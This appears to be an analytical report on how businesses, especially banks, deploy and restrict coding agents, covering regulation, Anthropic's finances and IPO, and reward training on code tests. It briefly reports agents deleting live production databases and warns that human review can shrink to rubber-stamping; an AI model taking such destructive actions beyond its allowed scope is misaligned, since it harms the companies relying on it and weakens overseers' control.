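There is no good public data on how companies behave after an agent damages their systems. Even the number of cases is unknown, because large companies can often keep accidents private, though founders of small companies sometimes describe theirs online. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing after both deletions, but that total doesn't show whether the affected companies, or cautious ones that read about the deletions, cut back.

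Since then, sellers have changed their default settings to require fewer approvals, most clearly with Claude Code's switch to auto mode. Auto mode uses a classifier as a safeguard, and accidents like these may have increased demand for it, but the classifier replaces a person's approval of most actions. Neither Anthropic nor any large customer appears to have responded to the accidents by having people check every step again.

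The cost of checking helps to explain why. Suppose one agent run in 50,000 deletes a live database, at a loss of $500,000. The average loss is $10 per run. Five minutes of review by an engineer who costs $90 an hour comes to $7.50, so reviewing every run is worthwhile if it catches every such mistake. If separate backups reduce the loss to $20,000, the average falls to 40 cents per run, and the same review costs almost 19 times as much as it could save. After an accident, a sensible company may therefore pay for backups and access controls, then let its agents run with less supervision than before.

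## How do banks and other regulated firms use coding agents?

Large banks have given coding agents to thousands of engineers. The banks seem to control what happens to the finished code more tightly than how long an agent may work on it. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) lists financial firms among corporate America's most aggressive adopters of AI, despite banks' reputation for caution. Most of the evidence comes from bank executives and suppliers, and no bank seems to have published a full account of what its agents may do on their own.

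### What five banks have deployed

The Citi figures below come from EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* and The Paypers' *Citi launches Arc AI agent platform for financial services*. The JPMorgan Chase figures come from IT Brew's *How JPMorgan Chase is using AI agents* (2026) and Blake's *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* (2026), which appeared on a little-known news site. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* covers the other three.

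| Bank | Tools | Reported scale | Work | Known limits and checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citi | Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition | About 14,000 engineers | Maintaining and developing older software | Unclear for Devin; Citi monitors agents on its own platform, Arc |
| JPMorgan Chase | Claude Code and an in-house testing agent | Testing agent in 80 services | Writing and running tests, general coding | Isolated environments, permissions set per task, review by an engineer |
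| Goldman Sachs | Claude Code, GitHub's tools | No figure for these tools | General coding | Largely engineers and quantitative specialists only |
| BNY | Eliza, an in-house platform | More than 400 AI-enabled products, not all for coding | Applications built by staff across the bank | Central governance of the platform |
| Deutsche Bank | Coding assistants | More than 15,000 developers | General coding | Developers answer for the code they commit |

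None of the five appears to have said who must approve a release to customers. The numbers are also counts of people with access, some of whom may rarely use the tools.

The strongest evidence of a large rollout comes from Citi, which began using Cognition's coding agent Devin in July 2025. Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on the third-quarter earnings call that spending on technology vendors had fallen by 30% in a year, and she credited the rollout with helping Citi keep more work in-house. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, projects that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026, or roughly $107,000 for each engineer with access. His projection is hard to believe without knowing how much of the fall in vendor spending came from Devin, and Citi has reported no such saving. Arc, the platform for building other agents, opened to developers first, with wider access planned.

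The best-described agent at JPMorgan Chase only tests software. It analyses a service's code, writes tests, finds test data and runs the tests. Michele Willis, a technology executive at the bank, told IT Brew that the results then go to a coding assistant, which can repair the code, and that an engineer reviews the output. The bank had built the agent into 80 services by February 2026. According to Blake, the bank runs Claude agents in containers, which are isolated software environments, and limits some engineers to $2,000 a month.

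Goldman Sachs has made bigger announcements but has shown fewer results publicly. In July 2025 its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that Devin would be "like our new employee", according to IBM's *Meet Devin the AI Software Engineer*. An IBM consultant calculated that a hypothetical 20% productivity gain would make the bank's 12,000 technologists work like 14,400. *Goldman’s Marco Argenti* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Argenti was saying that 12,000 staff were in the bank's first AI wave and that agents turn developers into managers of managers. How much of Goldman's software Devin now writes is unknown.

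### Why Goldman took the tools from its traders

For months Goldman also let traders and bankers use Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools. They built programs that tracked clients' trading and produced text and charts. In July 2026 Argenti praised this kind of work, which staff then handed over to developers. In October the bank restricted the tools to engineers and "strats", the quantitative developers who work between the trading desks and the technology department. Drawing on Bloomberg's report, Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Goldman Sachs* that the affected teams had no internal replacement for the tools and that some staff were annoyed.

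Cornelißen finds the bank's stated reasons weak and suspects that the real problem was a lack of rules and training. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, defends the change and expects other institutions to follow. A trader can use an agent to make a program that works at first, but trading desks don't have the process needed to keep it secure and correct for years, with records an auditor can follow. Gill Haus, the chief information officer of Chase, makes a similar distinction in TechTarget's *How AI is changing software development at JPMorgan Chase*. He wants people outside engineering to build things with AI, but engineers to remain responsible for security and reliability.

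On this reading, Goldman restricted who may direct an agent but didn't change how much freedom the agent has when an engineer uses it. BNY has tried to solve the same problem by letting staff build on a platform it governs. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. It isn't yet clear which approach works better, but all three banks still want AI to write code.

### Insurers, hospitals and government

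Other regulated firms have published less. In January 2026 the German insurer Allianz announced that it would adopt Claude Code and work with Anthropic on agents that keep a person involved in insurance tasks. The announcement doesn't show how many developers now use the tool.

The UK government ran a trial of AI coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025, with more than 1,000 staff across 50 departments. Participants reported saving 56 minutes a day and used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. The tools were weaker than today's agents, and METR's first trial showed that self-reported time savings are unreliable. Hospitals' use is even harder to assess. The clearest sign of caution there is that Claude Code still starts in manual mode under Anthropic's HIPAA settings.

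### American rules on models and agents

Until 17 April 2026, the main American guidance on models in banking was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter about how to build, check and monitor tools such as credit scores. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then replaced it with SR 26-2. American Banker complains that the new letter leaves banks to work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves.

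The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes ordinary software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A coding agent therefore falls outside the guidance, and so does most of the code it writes. If an agent rewrites a statistical credit-scoring model, however, the guidance presumably still applies to that model, since its definition of a model doesn't depend on who wrote the code. The agencies that issued the guidance say it is not enforceable, and they plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI.

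The OCC, which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls all AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. OCC (2026) bases the strictness of controls on how much harm a failure could do, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple agent that can send payments may need tighter control than an advanced one that only drafts documents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

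Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that a bank may write down what an agent can do alone and what needs approval, in terms precise enough to test. If the agent exceeds those limits, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. They could therefore fault a bank whose coding agent correctly repairs a neighbouring program that nobody asked it to change.

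Examiners may also ask whether human review works in practice. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a reviewer may need enough expertise, time and authority to reject or stop an action. The article lists controls such as kill switches and permissions no wider than the task requires. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also lists records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, and a way to reverse harmful actions.

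These are considerations for examiners and create no new duties for banks. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that other standards became harder to enforce in the same week. Since 2 November, OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to issue a formal criticism, called a matter requiring attention, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. New York's financial regulator comes closest to addressing agents' code directly. In May 2026 it noted that secure programming may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-generated code before it goes live, but this wording doesn't require those steps either.

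American regulators are also loosening their approach to suppliers. They have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance because some banks applied heightened oversight to every supplier regardless of risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. A bank is still responsible for what a supplier's agent does. It may also depend on a company it has no contract with, such as when the agent it buys from one firm runs on another firm's model.

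The FDIC has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments that haven't reached live systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. American regulators are also questioning banks more closely about how they limit, approve, track and shut down agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Still, much of what stops an agent from releasing its own code at American banks seems to come from the banks' own policies and their liability if something goes wrong.

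### Europe, Britain and Singapore

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their computer systems. The detailed rules under the act require the function that approves a change to be independent of those that request and carry it out. Firms also need a plan for undoing a change that fails.

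DORA makes no exception for code from an agent. If an engineer directs an agent and then approves its work, the sensible reading is that the change has no independent approval, because the engineer helped produce it. A second agent from the same supplier would be a doubtful substitute for an independent reviewer. But the rules refer to independent functions, which leaves some room for automated approval of minor, routine changes.

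DORA also covers the agent's supplier. A financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical function, the firm also needs rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. A bank could struggle to write that plan if its engineers can no longer maintain the code without the agent.

Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because AI could disrupt markets sooner than feared. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority's 2021 technology guidelines advised that no one person should be able to both write software and move it into live use. In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents. The 2021 principle matters more for coding agents, because without it one employee with an agent and broad access rights could do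 the work of a whole release team.

### One code change, from agent to production

Suppose a bank wants to replace a 30-year-old program that calculates interest on two million savings accounts. No bank seems to have published its complete process, so the illustration below combines the testing and review that JPMorgan Chase describes, the separation of duties in DORA, and common software release practices.

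| Stage | What the agent does | Human check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Request | Nothing yet | The manager responsible for savings accounts defines the change, and an engineer sets the agent's access |
| 2. Writing | Reads the old program and writes a new one in an isolated copy of the system | None |
| 3. Testing | Writes tests, runs them and repairs its mistakes | An engineer reviews the tests and their results |
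| 4. Code review | Opens a pull request and answers comments | A second engineer reads the code and accepts or rejects it |
| 5. Comparison | Runs both programs on past accounts and lists the differences | The manager decides which result is right |
| 6. Approval | Assembles the change record | Someone who neither requested nor wrote the change approves the release |
| 7. Release | Nothing, because it has no access to the live system | An engineer watches the first accounts and can restore the old program |

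The agent can work for hours at the second stage, and for much of the third, without anyone approving its steps. Several people then check its code before it affects a customer.

The comparison is useful because tests alone can't settle every question. For example, the two programs might disagree by one cent on 212 accounts because the old one rounds interest differently in leap years. The agent can find the difference quickly, but it can't tell from the code whether the old rounding was a mistake or something the bank promised its customers in 1996, so someone may have to look up the contract.

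A staged release limits the damage if everyone misses a fault. If a faulty program costs the bank $5 per account, releasing it to all two million accounts at once costs $10 million. Releasing it to 1% of them first costs $100,000, as long as the engineer notices the fault before releasing the program to more accounts.

### Why an agent may rewrite software but not approve a loan

A bank can test new software before customers depend on it by replaying past transactions and comparing the results with the old version's. If n replays show no differences, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of differences, p, is below about 3/n, because the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% at roughly that value. For a million replays, the limit is about three in a million. This assumes that future transactions resemble past ones, so the replays should cover unusual periods such as a leap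 year.

A bank can't test loan decisions this way. Suppose 3% of the loans approved by people default, and the bank wants to know whether the rate for an agent's loans is 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 5,300 loans approved by people and 5,300 approved by the agent, and would then have to wait, perhaps for years, to see who repays. It still couldn't observe whether the applicants the agent turned away would have repaid. An applicant who is unjustifiably refused may also lose a house, even if the bank later reverses its decision.

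The OCC's examples of risk levels only partly follow this reasoning. Crowell & Moring reproduces them in a table that separates software from lending and payments.

| Risk level | Software | Lending and payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | No example | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Code assistance for changes to internal code or data access | AI-assisted assessment of loan applications |
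| 3, moderate | No example | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | General code assistance | No example |

General help with code is at the bottom of the OCC's scale, and instant credit decisions are at the top. But the OCC puts changes to internal code at the same level as AI help with loan applications, so it doesn't regard an agent's code as harmless. The levels are only illustrations, and the OCC doesn't forbid even the uses it rates critical. If a bank bars agents from approving loans, it has probably decided for itself that the gain isn't worth the legal and financial risk.

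A bank can't reverse every software mistake. Restoring the old program won't recover leaked customer data or money that a stranger has received and spent. The case for letting agents rewrite software is strongest where the bank can compare the new program with the old one and correct errors afterwards, as it can with interest on savings.

The distinction also blurs when the software being written makes decisions itself. An agent that is not allowed to approve loans could still help write a program that approves thousands of them, and a bank that checks only whether AI approves loans could overlook this. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to classify a coding tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, not by its product label.

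### Do approval rules keep autonomy low?

These checks limit what a bank's coding agents can affect, however many engineers use them. An agent that can't reach a live system can do far less damage than the one that deleted PocketOS's database. The checks restrict less how long agents work alone, because neither DORA nor the OCC's framework limits the number of steps an agent may take before someone looks at its work.

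In the best available survey of what companies would allow, PYMNTS found that 43% of finance chiefs at firms using or testing agents would give agents moderate access to systems with human approval, and none would give them full access. This is only indirectly relevant to coding agents, because finance chiefs don't usually decide how engineers work, and the question was about access to systems, when an agent needs little of it to write code in a container.

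Approval probably restricts how much agents produce. If each change takes two hours to review and each engineer can spend two hours a day reviewing, the bank can release about one change per engineer per day, no matter how many agents it runs. The bank might ask agents for bigger changes, which would mean longer runs between checks. Bigger changes are also harder to review, so this would work only up to a point.

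EconoTimes reports that Citi's product launches built with Devin finished 30% to 40% faster than earlier ones, which is consistent with this kind of limit. If "faster" means they took 30% to 40% less time, agents could have done nearly all the coding in projects where coding took a little over a third of the time, without speeding up any other work. Many other explanations would also fit, and the figures have no comparison group.

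These checks may not always work. The OCC warns banks against reducing a reviewer's role to "a nominal click", and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that this happens easily. A bank's records could show a human approval for every release while the approvers read less and less of the code. Its agents would then have more autonomy than the records suggest.

It is well established that some cautious institutions buy coding agents in large numbers. It is much less certain that they use long unattended runs, because no bank has published how long its agents run, how often people reject their changes or how many releases go out without human approval. Their public accounts give no sign that they have asked for less autonomous models. JPMorgan Chase puts Claude in its own containers, and BNY and Citi have built platforms to govern their agents. Banks that can add such limits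 themselves can buy the same models as everyone else.

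## Does customer revenue or investor capital pay for more autonomous models?

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's research compute in early 2025, but by 2026 its customers were paying enough to cover all of it. Anthropic still depends on investors because it has ordered far more computing capacity than its current customers could pay for. Investors also put in larger sums as customers spend more. Google and Meta can develop similar models with profits from advertising, so they depend much less on selling AI to businesses. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's S-1, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

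### How customers replaced investors at Anthropic

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the S-1 to estimate the minimum Anthropic spent on research compute. It takes Anthropic's total compute spending and subtracts the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

The table compares that estimate with Anthropic's other costs, in billions of dollars. The figures for partner fees, which are mostly what cloud companies keep when they resell Claude, come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. "Everything else" is the remaining operating expenses, including salaries and pay in shares.

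| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Left after serving customers | 0.14 | 13.91 |
| Research compute, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Partner fees, sales and marketing | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Everything else, at most | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had $0.14 billion of revenue left after paying to serve its customers. Research compute cost at least $1.20 billion, so investors covered at least $1.06 billion of it, or 88%. A year later, Anthropic had $13.91 billion left after serving customers, more than twice the estimated cost of research compute. After partner fees, sales and marketing, it had about $10.7 billion.

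The company made an operating loss of $693 million in that second period because salaries and other costs exceeded the remaining revenue. Revenue covered about 96% of all operating expenses, compared with 36% a year earlier. Customers' and investors' money goes into one account, so there is no way to say how much of the research each group paid for.

Cash is a better test of whether Anthropic needed investors to keep operating, because some of its expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash. thezvi puts its cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, not far below the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, so most of the investors' money was still available to pay for future models.

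Investors had nevertheless largely financed the models that customers were paying for in 2026. In 2025 Anthropic had almost $4.6 billion in revenue and $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Investors had to cover the difference, almost two thirds of the expenses. That November, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which Menlo Ventures credits with making complex tasks possible with little human oversight. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled the following week. Payments from the 2026 customers could help finance the next models.

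### The third quarter

Anthropic's revenue still nearly covered its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, although growth had slowed. Revenue was $16.956 billion and the operating loss was $567 million, according to the amended filing of 2 November cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The expenses included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

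But compute had become much more expensive. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. It had spent $8.95 billion in the first half, so the third quarter alone accounted for about $9.9 billion. Of this, $5.0 billion went on capacity rented at short notice and at higher prices.

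Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third, when the company had to buy extra capacity at current prices. The ratio had risen from $0.40 in early 2025, partly because Anthropic had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand then grew faster than expected. Customer revenue can pay for research, but the amount left for it depends on what Anthropic pays for compute as well as on sales.

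The company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, almost the same total as in June.

### How much of the money comes from coding

The published breakdown of Anthropic's revenue separates usage-based payments from subscriptions, but it doesn't separate coding from other work. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that usage-based revenue rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and subscription revenue by $6.5 billion. Usage-based revenue can come from both a law firm that uses Claude to read contracts and a start-up that uses it to write software.

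Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left in the first half of 2026 after serving customers and paying for partners, sales and marketing. Research compute cost an estimated 55% or more of that. By a rough calculation, coding customers would have had to provide at least 55% of revenue to cover that compute on their own, assuming they were as profitable as other customers.

Claude Code alone made up about 18% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February. At that share, it would have covered about a third of estimated spending on research compute. Coding as a whole must have contributed more, because companies such as Cursor also buy Claude for their own coding tools, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more. Long agent runs may also be more or less profitable than short questions.

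Spending on coding is getting harder to separate from other spending because more large customers use more than one Anthropic product. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than half of the customers who had spent at least $100,000 over a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A bank might use Claude Code to build a customer service program, then pay for Claude again each time the program answers a customer. Only the first payment is for coding, although both depend on the coding agent.

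Not all research compute is spending on autonomy. The estimate also includes safety experiments, failed training runs and employees' use of Claude to summarise documents. Anthropic's accounts support the claim that customers can finance new models, but they don't show what those models are trained to do. It is reasonable to infer that coding customers provide a large part of the money.

### Customers and researchers share the same compute

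Customers also compete with research for computing capacity. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it allocates that capacity. It also says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it could supply.

Customer demand can slow a laboratory's research at first and speed it up later. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for customers and 70 for research. If customers want 20 more and the laboratory agrees, research falls to 50 units until new capacity arrives. But if the extra revenue pays for 60 more units the next year, the laboratory can give customers 70 and still raise research to 90.

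Anthropic seems to have protected research during its compute shortage. Serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, when research and internal use took at least 66%. Each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average, so Anthropic could probably have earned much more in those months by giving customers a larger share of its compute.

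The average overstates what the company gave up, because the next customer may pay less than existing ones or may want Claude only at busy times. If customers need 60 units of compute at noon and 20 at midnight, research can use the other 40 overnight without reducing sales. Still, a company that cared only about this year's revenue would be unlikely to have used two thirds of its compute for research while customers were waiting.

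Some computing capacity is also better suited to serving customers than to training models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic was running out of capacity to serve customers, so it rented Colossus 1, a large computing centre owned by Elon Musk's companies. The centre's mixture of chips made it inefficient for training. Renting a centre like this can meet customer demand without taking much away from research, although the money could have bought training capacity elsewhere.

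Other suppliers were short of capacity too. Tech Brew (2026) quotes the head of a cloud company as saying that the power available through 2026 was already "all spoken for". When capacity is this scarce, a laboratory can't immediately turn money into more research. It has to divert compute from its customers, pay a high price for short-term capacity or wait for what it has ordered.

### The share sale

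Anthropic's share sale took place on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company sold 956,351,354 new shares and existing shareholders sold 23,648,646, for a total of about $81.3 billion.

Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion from the share sale before bankers' fees, while existing shareholders kept the money from the shares they sold. The banks that arranged the sale had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring Anthropic another $12.2 billion at the same price. A private investment of $26 billion raised the total to $107 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

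The shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the $83 sale price. Anthropic received none of that increase, but a higher price makes it easier to raise money later. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 120 million shares at $83, but only about 90 million at $111.50.

The new investors have little say in how Anthropic spends their money. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. After the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make sure models are safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

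The sale brought in more than 13 times what Anthropic had spent on research compute in the first half of the year, enough to last almost seven years at that rate. But Anthropic doesn't intend to continue at that rate, and it raised the money largely because of what it has promised to buy.

### Paying for compute that hasn't arrived

Anthropic's amended S-1 lists total commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The often-cited figure of about $800 billion comes from outsiders who added up the deals in the original October filing, which left the total blank. Tom's Hardware arrived at $782 billion to $807 billion.

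The outside estimate includes $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity whose final price is uncertain. The official total leaves out arrangements without a fixed amount, which National Law Review reports could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Anthropic may therefore pay more than $1 trillion, or less if it can leave some contracts early.

The table shows five of the largest deals.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic leave? |
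| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |

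Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. Reuters estimated in September that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic's customers have no matching obligation. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that a fall in demand would put great pressure on the company's margins.

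Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments between those dates average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion. Revenue from its current customers could probably cover most of next year's compute payments, but not the larger ones that follow.

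Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, the company would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to pay for $116 billion of compute a year. Understanding AI similarly concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending.

The new capital would give Anthropic some time if sales stopped growing. Suppose revenue stays at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, while partner fees, sales, salaries and other costs stay at about $27 billion a year. After paying $447.5 billion for compute, the company would be about $218 billion short. It had about $132 billion in September and raised about $105 billion in November, so it could cover the shortfall but would have only about $19 billion left, with another $448 billion of commitments still to meet. This rough estimate leaves out tax, interest and any new compute.

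Amodei said on a podcast that if revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". He has also said it is better to lose customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. The company's later commitments may reflect greater confidence in demand, or a judgement that falling behind its rivals would be just as dangerous.

These contracts also make it expensive for Anthropic to slow down. Pausing training would free compute for customers, but pausing releases could reduce sales while Anthropic still had to pay Google and Amazon. Amodei's promise to resist business pressure will be hardest to keep when a large payment is due and a new model would help cover it.

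### How revenue attracts capital

Customer revenue and investor capital are separate in the accounts, but each depends on the other. Investors buy shares partly because customers are spending more, and their capital then pays for the compute needed to build better models and serve more customers.

Anthropic uses its sales to support its expansion. When it announced a large order of chips from Google and Broadcom in 2026, it also said its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In May it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By November, when its run rate was above $80 billion, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

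The public sale raised about $81 billion, almost the same as the run rate. If investors valued Anthropic strictly in proportion to its revenue, an engineering firm that added $1 million a year to its Claude bill would have enabled Anthropic to raise about $1 million more by selling the same fraction of itself. The firm's spending would have funded development both directly and through investors. But investors mostly pay for the growth they expect, so an extra dollar of revenue could attract much more than a dollar of capital, or none.

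Investors were already funding Anthropic in 2023, when its revenue was only $41 million. They may have cared more about what its research could eventually do than about its sales. Anthropic appeals to the same hope in its S-1, where it describes each Claude helping to build the next. If businesses bought few coding agents, investors might still pay for autonomous models, but probably not on the scale of 2026.

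Some investors also earn money from Anthropic directly. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more under certain conditions. They also rent computing capacity to Anthropic and resell Claude. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Critics call these arrangements circular. If Google invests $1 billion and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google gets the money back and also owns a larger stake in Anthropic. Anthropic can still use the chips to train a model, but the investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence than one from a pension fund would be.

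Lenders provide a growing part of the money. In a typical deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. Hindustan Times describes one such deal worth $35 billion and another worth $63 billion. Anthropic's rent has to repay the lenders, so they depend on its future customers almost as much as its shareholders do.

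### The wider industry

Menlo Ventures estimates that AI earns $1.70 in revenue for every $1 spent on training. At that ratio, its estimate of $176.8 billion in business spending implies that the industry spends about $104 billion on training. The firm, an investor in Anthropic, interprets the ratio as evidence that agents are already paying back investments in model development.

The ratio compares revenue, not profit, with the cost of training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after covering the costs of serving customers, paying partners, and sales and marketing. If the whole industry did as well, the $1.70 of revenue per dollar of training would leave about $1.12, before most salaries. Many sellers are probably less profitable, and companies such as Cursor also keep part of the revenue.

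Timing also makes the ratio hard to interpret. This year's revenue comes largely from models that labs trained earlier, while much of this year's training is for models they haven't sold yet. A lab that doubled its training budget would immediately look less profitable, even if the new models later earned far more than they cost.

OpenAI probably depends more on investors than Anthropic does. Its annualised revenue of about $50 billion is well below Anthropic's, and Microsoft takes a share of it. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic made its first operating profit.

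OpenAI's figures for cash and compute are older and less certain. According to press reports in February 2026, OpenAI used about $8 billion in cash in 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion, and planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If the $600 billion plan still holds and covers five years, it averages $120 billion a year, which is similar to Anthropic's later payments but more than twice OpenAI's current revenue.

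For now, OpenAI also has to raise this money without selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year. Altman has said the company delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns. Businesses that buy Codex are only one group whose payments could support OpenAI's research, because the company also earns revenue from millions of people who use ChatGPT at home.

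Google has no such need for AI customers and could keep training coding agents for years even if every business stopped paying for them. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. That was 18 times the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute that year. According to Understanding AI, Google was also one of only two companies other than banks with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June.

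Meta is in a similar position. Its social networks earned it a net profit of about $60 billion in 2025, but in October 2026 it was trying to raise as much as $95 billion. Compute has become so expensive that even very profitable companies look for outside capital, but lenders can rely on Meta's advertising income whether or not its AI has any customers.

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, gets some of its money from Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute. Later agreements raised this to about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute is delivered. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic. A business that buys Claude Code may therefore also help pay for a competing model.

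## Do laboratories favour code because customers pay for it or because it can be checked?

Laboratories were training models on code before it earned them much money, largely because software can check whether a program works. Customer spending has since expanded this training and probably helps push it towards longer tasks, where automatic checks are less reliable. Laboratories also want coding agents for their own research. Because all three motives favour code, the evidence can only partly separate their effects.

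### How a model learns from tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and software adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. When the reward is verifiable, an automatic check determines which attempts succeeded. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that checks such as compiling or running a program don't rely on another model to assess the result.

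Many of the tasks come from old repairs to real software. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to turn a GitHub pull request into a task. Software separates the programmer's repair from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its faulty state. It then confirms that the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. Agents can do much of this preparation. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), agents work out which other software a project needs, how to build the project and which tests a change affects.

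Training on one task then takes five steps.

1. The model receives the faulty project and a description of what to fix, but not the original repair or the hidden tests.
2. It makes several separate attempts. These differ because there is some chance in which token the model produces next.
3. Software runs the hidden tests on each result. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.
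4. An attempt that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.
5. Software compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model's internal numbers accordingly.

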